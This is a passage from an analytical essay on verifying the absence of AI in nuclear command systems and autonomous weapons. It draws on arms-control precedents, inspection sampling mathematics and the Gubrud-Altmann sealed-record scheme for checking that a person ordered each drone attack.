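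Some visible differences were only labels. The United States added a curved fairing, or strakelet, where the wing meets the fuselage on the B-52G bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles. Satellites could see it, but removing it would not have made the aircraft any less able to carry or launch the missiles. A computer labeled "no AI installed" would offer the same kind of evidence.

New START, which took effect in 2011, added direct access. A state could exempt a bomber or a submarine's launch tube from the treaty's limits by converting it so that the bomber could not use nuclear weapons or the tube could not launch a ballistic missile. When a state used a new conversion method, it showed the result to the other side in an *exhibition*. Inspectors could later examine other converted items.

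The United States physically altered its B-1B bombers to remove their nuclear capability. Between 2007 and 2011, workers welded a metal sleeve into the attachment points for the external pylons that could have carried nuclear cruise missiles. They also removed two cable connectors from each weapons bay, so the crew could no longer send the signal that prepares a nuclear weapon there to explode. Russian officials saw a converted B-1B at an exhibition in March 2011. Because the United States converted the whole fleet, any nuclear-capable B-1B would have been a violation.

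Russia was much less satisfied with two later conversions. The United States converted 41 of its B-52H bombers, mainly by removing the switch and connecting equipment that crews used to enable nuclear weapons. It also disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident missile submarines, 56 in all. On 5 February 2018, the day both sides had to meet the treaty's limits, the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that these bombers and tubes were incapable of nuclear use. Russian officials worried that the United States could reverse the changes. The United States replied that it had followed the treaty, which did not require conversions to be irreversible. Russia raised the complaint again when it suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with the dispute unresolved.

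These inspectors had far better access than anyone had at Aegis Ashore, but they could not learn from looking at a converted tube how many spare parts the host had in storage or how quickly its technicians could install them. The B-52H was harder to judge because part of the fleet kept its nuclear role, so the parts and the people who knew how to install them remained available.

A host could similarly disconnect an AI system from a launch console by removing the network card that links the console to the analysis computer, filling the empty socket with resin and showing the result to a rival. This would support the claim that no machine path runs through that socket. For the claim to last, the host would also have to convert every console of that type or explain what prevents it from fitting a spare card. Deleting the card's driver would also break the connection, but it would leave nothing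 for inspectors to see, and the host could reverse it in minutes.

### Radiation checks on objects declared non-nuclear

Inspectors under New START sometimes found an object that might have been a warhead but that the host said was not. They could ask to check it with a radiation detector. The host could keep the object covered, since the detector only had to count neutrons.

They first checked that the detector worked by testing it with a small radioactive source. Next they measured the *background*, the neutrons that come from cosmic rays and the surroundings. They then placed the detector near the object and compared the new count with the background.

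The background count varies randomly, so the two sides need a threshold. If the background averages *b* neutrons in a measuring period, the count typically varies by about √*b*, and a reasonable threshold is *b* + 4√*b*. With an average background of 100, the detector would flag any count above 140, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 measurements.

Plutonium exceeds this threshold easily. Weapons-grade plutonium is about 6 percent plutonium-240, and each gram of that isotope emits roughly 1,000 neutrons a second. Four kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium therefore emit about 240,000 neutrons a second. If nothing blocks them, around 19,000 a second cross each square metre at a distance of one metre, compared with about 100 from the background.

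The test has limits. Thick plastic or water can absorb neutrons, so inspectors have to watch for bulky shielding. Highly enriched uranium emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium, so a bomb that used only uranium could pass. A pass also applies only to the object tested, so inspectors need rules on where they may go and which objects they may choose. Within these limits, the test is very useful to rivals because it confirms that plutonium is absent from an object without revealing how the object works.

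AI has no comparable signature, because a trained model is information, not a material. A memory chip that holds a model has the same mass and atoms as one that holds maps, and gives off no special radiation. Plutonium emits neutrons even when nobody is using the weapon, and the host can't stop it. A stored model does nothing until someone runs it, and even then only a large one draws noticeable power.

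A nuclear warhead also can't work without nuclear material, whereas the same AI model can run on many kinds of chip. Inspectors therefore have to examine the memory and software to rule out a small model, and doing so would usually reveal much more about a launch system than a neutron count reveals about a warhead.

### The 1994 detargeting agreement

On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May they would stop aiming their strategic nuclear missiles at each other's countries. A missile's guidance computer stores the coordinates of its target, so each side would remove any coordinates in the other's territory, for example by replacing them with a point in the open ocean or leaving the target blank.

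The two presidents offered only their word and set up no inspections. A useful inspection would have been hard to arrange, because an officer would have had to read the memory of a rival's guidance computer, which could contain information as sensitive as war plans. Clinton still presented the promise as fact in his 1995 State of the Union address, telling Americans that no Russian missile was pointed at their children.

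In 1988, when the Senate was debating the INF Treaty, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci testified that the Soviet Union could retarget its long-range missiles on Europe "with some disruption to their programming", according to the Congressional Research Service. He said that the United States could do the same and that nothing in the treaty prevented it.

Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel explained in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) why the 1994 agreement had little military significance. Commanders could reload the old targets within seconds. An accidental launch might also still have been dangerous, because a Russian missile without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. If that is right, Russia could have kept its promise about the target setting without making the missile any less dangerous.

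An earlier measure was harder to reverse. In 1991, when George H. W. Bush took the American Minuteman II missiles off alert, technicians locked a safety switch in each silo so that a launch signal could not ignite the motor. To undo this, crews would have had to travel to hundreds of silos. A rival still couldn't see the switches from space, but it might have noticed the traffic, and it would have had hours to react.

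A command system that has AI built in but switched off is in the same position as a detargeted missile. The host might truthfully say that officers see no model-generated recommendations in peacetime, but that could become false within minutes of an inspection if an administrator can turn them on from a menu. The claim also means little if the system turns AI back on automatically in an emergency, just as the Russian missiles reportedly returned to their wartime targets. A host should therefore describe the system's default settings and emergency modes as well as its normal mode. Removing the model's files would be somewhat better than switching the AI off, and removing the computer that can run it would be better still.

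### What the Perimeter crew could decide

In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership. Because the Soviet Union kept it secret, the United States had no chance to question any claim about what part people played in it. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, made the system widely known in 1993 after interviewing Russian specialists.

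According to Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, the system was normally inactive, but the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground shaking, and for contact with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority passed to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

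Other insiders described a more automatic system. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that sensors could trigger a launch even if all the leaders and command centres had been destroyed. David Hoffman, drawing on Yarynich and other sources, wrote in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic system, but that the leadership rejected it and kept the crew.

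The accounts partly conflict because people used one name for several things. A designer might have been describing a proposal, while an officer described the system that entered service. "Automatic" could also apply to different steps. Once a command rocket was in the air, its signal was supposed to launch missiles without help from the silo crews. People could therefore call Perimeter automatic because of that step, or human-controlled because of the people in the bunker.

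The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Russia has not published evidence that would settle what the crew could decide. Most specialists now accept that the Soviet version required human action in the bunker, but this rests mainly on the memories of former insiders. Even if the specialists are right, it is unclear whether the officers were expected to judge if retaliation still made sense or to follow a checklist once the conditions were met. The bunker and its equipment would have looked the same in either case.

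A host state that keeps a human in the loop would face the same doubts today. Inspectors can confirm from a console that it needs an officer's key, but not whether the officer's orders permit a refusal. They would need to read the standing orders, watch training exercises and find out what happened to officers who refused. Retired staff could help, but only if interviewers asked about each step separately, because asking whether the Perimeter system as a whole was automatic led to years of disagreement.

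### Physical difference, cost of reversal and access

The table compares the precedents by what a verifier could observe, how hard it would have been for the host to restore the missing capability, and how close the verifier could get. It lists the B-1B separately because Russia's 2018 complaint concerned only the other conversions.

| Case | Physical difference | Cost of reversal | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
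| Aegis Ashore | None that Russia could confirm from outside | Disputed: software changes or major construction | Both sides proposed checks, but none took place |
| B-1B conversion | Welded sleeves and missing connectors | Workshop time for each aircraft | Exhibition and inspections |
| B-52H and Trident conversions | Missing or disabled parts | Disputed: Russia considered them reversible | Exhibitions and inspections |
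| Radiation checks | No neutrons above the background | Low: the host could bring in a warhead later | A detector beside the covered object |
| Detargeting | None | Seconds | None |
| Perimeter's crew | None that would reveal the crew's discretion | Unknown, but new orders might be enough | None, apart from former insiders |

The longer it takes to reconnect AI, the longer a verifier can rely on what it saw. Suppose inspectors make unannounced visits at random times, on average every 90 days, and always recognise an attempt to reconnect AI if they arrive while it is under way. If reconnection takes *t* days, the chance that they catch it is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/90). That is about 49 percent for 60 days of construction, about 1 percent for one day of work, and roughly one in 780,000 for a setting that takes ten seconds to change. More frequent visits would hardly improve the chance of catching a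 change to the setting, but a host could improve it a great deal by replacing the setting with something that takes weeks to rebuild.

Unlike plutonium, AI does not provide a physical difference by itself, so the host has to build one. A rule like one in the INF Treaty would encourage this. According to the Congressional Research Service, if a state had tested one launcher with a banned missile, all launchers of that type counted as banned. An agreement on AI could likewise count every console of a given type as connected if the host connects a model to one of them. A host that wanted AI in its conventional command posts would then have a strong reason to give its nuclear posts a visibly different console, with no socket for attaching a model.

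## On-site inspections: access, sampling and undeclared systems

A console with no socket for an AI link reassures a rival only if the rival's inspectors can examine it. Two international bodies have long experience with on-site inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes aren't producing material for weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Neither inspects nuclear command systems (NC3), so their rules would have to be adapted to verify that no AI is connected to one.

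### From the first declaration to a dispute

Inspections start from the boundary the host declares, which should cover more than the systems in dispute. Under the IAEA's 1997 model Additional Protocol (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), a state supplies a map of each nuclear site and describes every building on it, including the building's use and contents. A host claiming that AI is absent from a command post could similarly describe every room there, including those it says hold no computers.

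This much detail makes it harder to lie consistently. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of the mineral barite, supposedly to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

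The first visit, which the host knows about well in advance and which may take weeks, turns the declaration into a record that later inspectors can use. Inspectors carry out the architecture audit, photograph the sealed sockets and record serial numbers and software hashes. The IAEA similarly compares a nuclear plant's floor plans with the building, sometimes using instruments that can detect changes to rooms or find underground spaces.

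On later visits, inspectors check whether anything has changed, so surprise matters more. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets it make some routine inspections, chosen by random sampling, without notice. The state can refuse individual inspectors, and its officials can accompany the others without delaying them. Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves and have to ask the staff to do it. Nuclear commanders would insist on that rule for a launch console, but then the host's own officers would carry out every test.

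Inspectors also need access to places the host did not declare. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can request access to "[a]ny location specified by the Agency" with at least 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. On a site that inspectors are already visiting, the minimum notice is normally two hours, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021).

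The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site's perimeter. That may be quick enough for a chemical plant, where traces remain in pipes and soil, but the inspected state could delete an AI model in minutes. The procedure is also politically difficult to use, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

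Managed access protects the host's secrets during these visits. At a chemical site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and restrict sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose. If it refuses full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question some other way.

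The convention also allows the host to log off its computers and cover electronic systems. Chemical inspectors can usually work around that, but AI inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. An agreement on AI would therefore have to give inspectors access to the ports, cables and memory chips, while letting the host conceal other information. The host could load dummy targets before the visit, cover the maps, and label each cable with a code number instead of its destination.

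Some visits will end in disagreement. An unlisted network card found in a cabinet may be a forgotten spare or one end of a hidden link. The two sides should agree in advance that both will seal any such item, that the host will have a fixed number of days to explain it, and that a joint technical commission will examine the explanation. The IAEA takes unresolved cases to its Board of Governors, whose 35 member states can refer them to the UN Security Council.

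The rules also have to cover refusal of access. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and by the end of that month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA, 2025). Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities (EU, 2026). An AI inspectorate should also be able to report "no conclusion", so that a host can't present a refusal as a clean result and the inspectorate doesn't have to accuse it of cheating.

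### How many consoles to inspect

A host with many similar consoles doesn't have to open them all. Let *N* be the number of consoles, *k* the number that the host has secretly connected to AI, and *n* the number that inspectors choose at random. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of them contain no connected console. The probability that the sample includes at least one is therefore

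*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

If 5 of 100 consoles are connected and inspectors check 20 at random, the chance that they miss all five is (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 32 percent. They would therefore find at least one connected console about 68 percent of the time. To raise that to 95 percent, they would have to inspect 45 consoles.

This assumes that inspectors always recognise a connected console when they examine one. The table shows what happens if they recognise it only half the time, and what happens if the host connects just one console.

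| Consoles inspected (of 100) | 5 connected, always recognised | 5 connected, recognised half the time | 1 connected, always recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 41% | 20% |
| 45 | 95% | 72% | 45% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The figures in the third column assume independent mistakes, such as a tired inspector overlooking a cable. If the host hides the link in a way the inspectors don't know about, they will probably miss it in every console. More inspections wouldn't help then, and the verifier would do better to improve its methods.

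Random selection also works only if the host can't prepare the chosen consoles. Inspectors should draw the numbers after they arrive, when the host can no longer move equipment between sites.

### What a clean result does to suspicion

A verifier's belief after an inspection depends on its belief beforehand. Suppose there are 1,000 host countries, and 200 of them are cheating by connecting 5 of their 100 consoles. The initial chance that any one host is cheating is therefore 20 percent. Inspectors examine 20 consoles in each host country. All 800 honest hosts pass, and about 64 of the 200 cheating hosts also pass. The chance that a host with a clean result is cheating is then 64/864, or about 7 percent.

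That calculation leaves out cheating at undeclared sites. If half the cheats keep their AI in places the inspectors don't know about, those 100 hosts all pass, as do about 32 of the other 100. The chance that a host is cheating after a clean result is then 132/932, or about 14 percent, only slightly better than the original 20 percent.

A perfect inspection of every declared console would bring it down only to 100/900, or 11 percent. To lower it further, the verifier has to look for undeclared systems.

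Two officials can draw very different conclusions about the likelihood of cheating from the same visit. An official who initially put the chance of cheating at 60 percent, and who thinks half of any cheating would be at undeclared sites, would still put that chance at about 50 percent after a clean result.

### Why sampling says little about a national command centre

The formula assumes that all consoles are interchangeable. That may be reasonable for a hundred launcher consoles of the same type, but a country has one main national command centre and perhaps a few backups, each with different equipment. If the host wanted AI to influence a launch decision, it would probably install the AI in one of these centres, where senior officers assess an attack and brief the president. Finding no AI in twenty consoles at missile bases would be weak evidence that the command centres have none.

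The verifier therefore has to treat the centre as a separate category with *N* = 1, which inspectors either examine or don't. A sample of the equipment inside would probably miss a hidden link, and a single link could be enough to connect the AI system to the decision. Inspectors would have to examine the whole room, which the host has more reason to close to them than any other.

### How the IAEA concludes that nothing is hidden

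The IAEA has faced the problem of undeclared sites for decades. It has a duty to verify the "correctness and completeness" of states' declarations (IAEA, 2013), meaning that everything declared is as described and nothing is missing. Its inspectors used to concentrate on the material that states declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection. After the discovery of that programme in 1991, the agency gave more weight to completeness.

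The strongest result the IAEA can report is the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. It can draw this conclusion only for a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must also complete its evaluations and find no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared locations, or undeclared material or activities anywhere else. If the evaluation of undeclared activities is unfinished, the agency concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

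To reach the broader conclusion, analysts compare the state's accounts and reports, inspectors' measurements, evidence from seals and cameras, satellite images, public documents and tips from national intelligence agencies. At suspicious sites, inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which may find unexplained particles of uranium or plutonium. A state hiding a secret programme would have to keep all of this evidence consistent.

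The broader conclusion is still an inference from finding nothing after a thorough search. The IAEA acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance and aims for "credible" assurance instead. It first drew the conclusion about a state in 1999. In the report for 2025, it drew it for 75 states, while evaluations continued for another 63 with the necessary agreements. It could not draw it for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material.

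Baker found no known major failures under this stronger system, whereas the older one repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. That is encouraging, although the record would not include undiscovered violations.

The method has never been applied to a nuclear-armed state's military. In the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the IAEA draws conclusions only about material in selected facilities. The American Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets the United States decide when and where to use managed access, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. The protocol is partly meant to help the IAEA develop inspection techniques for use elsewhere.

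### Why AI has no equivalent of material accounting

Much of the IAEA's confidence comes from bookkeeping. A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 150 should have 550 left, its *book inventory*. If inspectors measure 549, the missing kilogram is *material unaccounted for*. The cause may be measurement error or plutonium stuck in the pipes, but a difference too large for those causes to explain needs investigating. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a first bomb.

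Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by checking a plant's inventory, because anyone who takes 8 kilograms leaves the plant 8 kilograms short. But if a technician copies an AI model from an approved intelligence computer to a launch console, the original is still there and the inventory still balances. The host can also download a model that was never on any inventory. An AI inspectorate therefore couldn't detect undeclared copies by counting the declared models.

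Nuclear inspectors can wipe surfaces to collect uranium particles, which can remain in a building for years after the equipment has gone. AI inspectors have no good equivalent. Deleted files and old logs can reveal that a model once ran on a computer, but the host can remove this evidence by replacing the drive.

Inspectors can still account for hardware. Network cards, memory modules and sealed consoles have serial numbers, and each can be in only one place. Baker suggests this kind of accounting for the specialised chips used to train large models. In a command post, this accounting would show whether the host had moved a declared card into a console, but not whether the host had secretly bought an ordinary card.

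### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) explains why states often refuse inspections even when an agreement would save both sides money and reduce the danger they face. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating (the *transparency requirement*), but they must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (the *security requirement*). If meeting the first requirement means violating the second, no level of access is acceptable to both sides.

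In their model, one state may secretly try to arm while the other monitors it. In slightly changed notation, the transparency requirement is

*c* + *δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG*.

Here *c* is the cost of trying to arm, *λ* is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects it. *S* is the value the agreement creates and detection would put at risk, *G* is what the cheating state gains by arming, and *δ* is how much the states value the next period compared with the present one. The left side is the cheating state's expected total loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

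For example, let *c* = 1, *S* = 10 and *G* = 30, with *δ* close to 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring has to detect at least 11 percent of attempts. If the state can arm faster, so that the chance is 20 percent, monitoring has to detect about 38 percent.

The model assumes that a successful attempt becomes known immediately. That fits a state that tests a nuclear bomb, but not one that secretly connects AI to a console. If a successful attempt stays secret unless monitoring detects it, the bracket becomes just *τ*. With the other numbers unchanged, the 11 percent in the example rises to 20 percent. But a host might gain less from a capability it can't show anyone, because part of the benefit of arming in the model is a stronger bargaining position.

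Iraq shows that a host can be honest about its weapons and still have a security reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because he thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but the inspections never convinced the world of this, and the United States invaded in 2003.

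Inspections of NC3 are especially risky for the host. To show that no machine path runs from AI to a launch order, the host would have to reveal every link into the authorising equipment. An enemy could use a complete diagram of those links to choose which cables to cut and which radios to jam. An inspector who watches a drill learns how quickly orders go out, and may see which backup takes over if the main centre fails. Even the list of sites could serve as a target list. Access good enough to prove that AI is absent could therefore make a disarming first strike more tempting.

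Two properties of a technology help explain how severe the trade-off will be. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors will see many secrets unrelated to what they are looking for.

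Battleships were in widespread use but easy to recognise, so the naval powers could limit them in 1922 without inspections. Civilian uranium enrichment is hard to distinguish from military enrichment, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But enrichment has few uses, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Limiting anti-satellite weapons involved both problems by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites had become important to many parts of the armed forces. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on limits in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989.

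AI also has both problems, which suggests that a general ban on military AI would be very hard to verify. A narrow absence claim is more promising because the host can reduce both. It can improve distinguishability by making launch consoles look different from other computers. It can also keep the consoles in separate rooms and off the networks that serve conventional forces, so that inspectors see less. Managed access would still have to protect the secrets of the launch system itself.

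States rarely accept this much inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

### Reinstatement time and the interval between visits

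Inspectors can establish only what is true while they are there. How long the result stays useful depends on the reinstatement time, which is how long the host would need after the inspectors leave to let AI output affect the decision again, including any work to install and test the link. The verifier should estimate this time by assuming that the host has already bought the parts and rehearsed the job.

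If the reinstatement time *R* is longer than the interval between visits *T*, the host can't finish before the inspectors return, and they have a chance to find the unfinished work. If *R* is shorter, AI could be working for up to *T* − *R* of each interval. With visits every 90 days and a reinstatement time of 10 days, that is 80 days out of 90.

The IAEA plans its inspections in much the same way. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into parts for a bomb. For separated plutonium, the estimate is weeks or less, so the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. It allows a year for material that would first need further enrichment.

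Whether an inspection finds an AI system also depends on how quickly the host can remove it. A host that can delete a model in ten minutes can pass any inspection announced two hours ahead, however often inspectors come. Unannounced visits work better if removing the system means taking out hardware, because inspectors might reach the room first.

Some hosts might want AI only in a crisis, when they would probably expel the inspectors. The reinstatement time therefore has to be longer than the crisis as well as the interval between visits. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. If connecting AI takes two months of construction, a host that starts when a similar crisis begins will finish too late. If it takes an hour, even an inspection the day before offers little reassurance. The expulsion would at least warn the rival that something might have changed.

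### Whether it is enough to make cheating risky

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to be useful. The IAEA expects its safeguards to deter states through the risk of early detection, and Coe and Vaynman show that monitoring never has to be perfect if it reveals no other military secrets. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's main task as the timely detection of *significant quantities* of diverted material, and warns against basing verification on worst-case thinking.

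How well a given detection rate deters cheating depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. If *p* is the chance of detection, *G* the gain from undetected cheating and *L* the loss from getting caught, cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. The gain must be more than twice the loss if the chance of detection is 68 percent, but only just over a quarter of the loss if it is 20 percent.

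The argument is convincing for a large force with many similar consoles. A host that gave AI authority over one launcher in a hundred would gain little, and one that did so on a large scale would probably get caught. The host must also face a real loss if caught. It has a strong reason not to risk detection if a rival would respond by automating its own forces, but even a high detection rate may not deter the host if the rival would only protest.

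The argument is much weaker for a national command centre. Eight kilograms is a meaningful threshold for plutonium, and a few extra missiles hardly matter to a country that already faces a thousand. But a single model that influences how the president understands an attack could affect the use of the entire arsenal, so a verifier could not safely ignore even one.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable" because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs, and a determined adversary could easily disguise the code's purpose.

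That is probably right for a claim that no AI information reaches a president, since checking it would involve intelligence agencies that no rival will ever be allowed to enter. But it is too pessimistic about a claim that no machine path leads into a simple, isolated launch console. Inspectors could check the console's wiring and read its short program, and a host that wanted to cheat would have to rebuild equipment the inspectors had already photographed and sealed.

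## Sealed records that show a person gave the order

An armed drone is harder to check than a simple launch console, because the same sensors and computer could let it attack under an operator's control or on its own. Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to rule out autonomous attacks in advance, so they proposed checking each attack afterwards. The state would record what the operator saw and did, and seal the record so that inspectors would notice any later change.

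Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, conceded that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons. But inspectors might well be able to verify a rule that an accountable person must decide on each use of force. The host can prove compliance by showing that a person made each decision, and can collect the evidence during each attack. These records support a claim that AI had no authority over past attacks, but they don't show whether the same weapon could attack by itself in the future.

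### How the scheme works

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) restated the scheme with a few changes. A treaty would require a person to control every attack by a remotely operated weapon, and an international organisation would check that states comply. Under the original proposal, states would also have to register all such weapons with the organisation.

During an attack, the operator's console saves the video and other data on the screen, the commands it sends and receives, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also saves codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Physical keys required to operate the console could store those codes. The state keeps the record, which runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to fire.

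A device on the console then calculates a hash of the record and stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a *glass box*, because its hardware and software are open to examination, and call the hash and time together a *use of force identifier*.

The weapon has its own glass box, which detects a missile launch or gun firing and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the console's box sends its identifier over the radio link, and the weapon's box stores that too.

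Inspectors visit periodically to copy the identifiers from both boxes and check that the boxes still work. For more frequent collection, Altmann suggests that the state could gather the identifiers on a national server for the organisation to download. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the organisation asks for the full records of selected attacks. It hashes each record and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

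The delay protects military secrets, since live monitoring could help an enemy during the fighting. Until the state hands over a record, the organisation has only hashes and times. Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who broke into its database would find "only strings of gibberish". The hashes would be gibberish, but the times would show when and how often each console had been used, which could interest an enemy.

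### A worked example

Suppose an operator uses a drone to attack an armoured vehicle. The times and codes below are invented, and a real hash would be much longer.

| Time | Event | What is stored |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:05.0 | The operator selects the vehicle | The state's record includes the screen and the operator's hands |
| 14:03:12.0 | The operator gives the command to fire | The console's box stores this time and the hash 7c41 |
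| 14:03:13.4 | The drone launches a missile | The drone's box stores this time and the hash b092 |
| 14:03:14.1 | The console's identifier reaches the drone | The drone's box stores 7c41 and the command time, 14:03:12.0 |

Nine months later, the inspectors ask for the record. Its hash is still 7c41, so the record has not changed since the attack. The command came 1.4 seconds before the launch. The drone's box contains 7c41, which shows that the drone was in contact with that console.

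Other results would be suspicious, but most of them could also have an innocent cause.

| What the inspectors find | Suspicious explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The record's hash is e19a instead of 7c41 | Someone altered the record | A damaged disk changed part of the file |
| Both boxes contain 7c41, but the state has no record to hand over | The state is hiding the record | An enemy strike destroyed the control station's files |
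| The drone's box shows a launch, but neither box contains a console identifier | The drone fired without a command | The console's box was broken |
| The command time is 14:03:14.0, after the launch at 14:03:13.4 | The drone fired first and the operator approved afterwards | The two clocks disagreed |

If the state had erased a civilian car from one frame of the video, inspectors would know that the file had changed but not how. A treaty would therefore have to require backup copies and specify how many unexplained failures count as a violation.

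The boxes would also have to synchronise their clocks regularly, using a time signal that the host can't manipulate. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by more than a second a day, which is enough to reverse the recorded order of two events 0.6 seconds apart. Alternatively, the console could send a code with the command to fire, and the drone's box could time the arrival of the code and the launch on the same clock.

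Inspectors would already have all the identifiers, so they could compare the times for every recorded attack. They would need the full records only to learn what the operator saw and did.

### What a matching record leaves open

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was true at that moment. If the host fed false video into the console, the box would seal it and the hashes would still match. This is a bigger problem than it was in 2013, because AI can now generate convincing video of a pair of hands or a street. Inspectors could make forgery harder by sealing the camera to the box and having the box display a new random number in the camera's view during each attack. Old footage would then show the wrong number, although software that generates video fast enough could add the right one.

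The record also can't fully establish who gave a command, which Gubrud and Altmann admit is difficult to prove. An officer could lend someone a key, for instance.

A genuine record that the right officer gave an order doesn't prove that the officer made an independent judgment. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) argues that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. People readily defer to a machine's advice, so a perfect set of records could come from officers who approved whatever the computer indicated.

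Gubrud and Altmann want a stricter standard, under which the commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on machine assessment or target recognition. That comes close to requiring that the commander had no information from AI. A record could disprove this if the video showed a software label reading "hostile" on the vehicle, but it could not prove it, because the commander might have read a model's assessment an hour earlier. A record of the Minab school strike would likewise have started too late to show how the site got onto a target list.

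The scheme also can't show that the state recorded every attack. If the state used an unregistered drone, or a registered one with its box disconnected, there would be no identifier to check. Numbering the identifiers in sequence would reveal a deleted entry, but not an attack that no box recorded.

Weapons that destroy themselves on impact pose another difficulty. The explosion would destroy the drone's box, so Altmann proposes sending its data to the control station just before impact and calculating both hashes there. Inspectors would then have no surviving device from the weapon to check against the station's records. One-way attack drones have become a standard weapon in Ukraine, so this exception could cover a large share of all attacks. Altmann says that the rules for such weapons still need to be worked out and that researchers need to study cheating systematically.

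### How inspectors might catch cheating

Altmann would let the organisation pick attacks to check at random, or challenge a particular attack if it had doubts. Records are much easier to examine than command posts, so the samples could be large. If a state carried out 10,000 recorded attacks in a year and forged the records of 100 of them, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including a forgery, though inspectors would still have to recognise it.

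A reaction that seems too fast for a person could justify a challenge. People need about a fifth of a second to react to even a simple signal, and much longer to judge whether a vehicle is a legitimate target. If a drone repeatedly fired within half a second of a vehicle coming into view, a person was probably not making the decision.

A state could program its drones to wait ten seconds before firing, but that would sacrifice much of the benefit of autonomy, since Altmann considers faster reaction the strongest military reason for wanting it. The drones could still attack without an operator, though, and a state might want autonomy mainly to save on staff.

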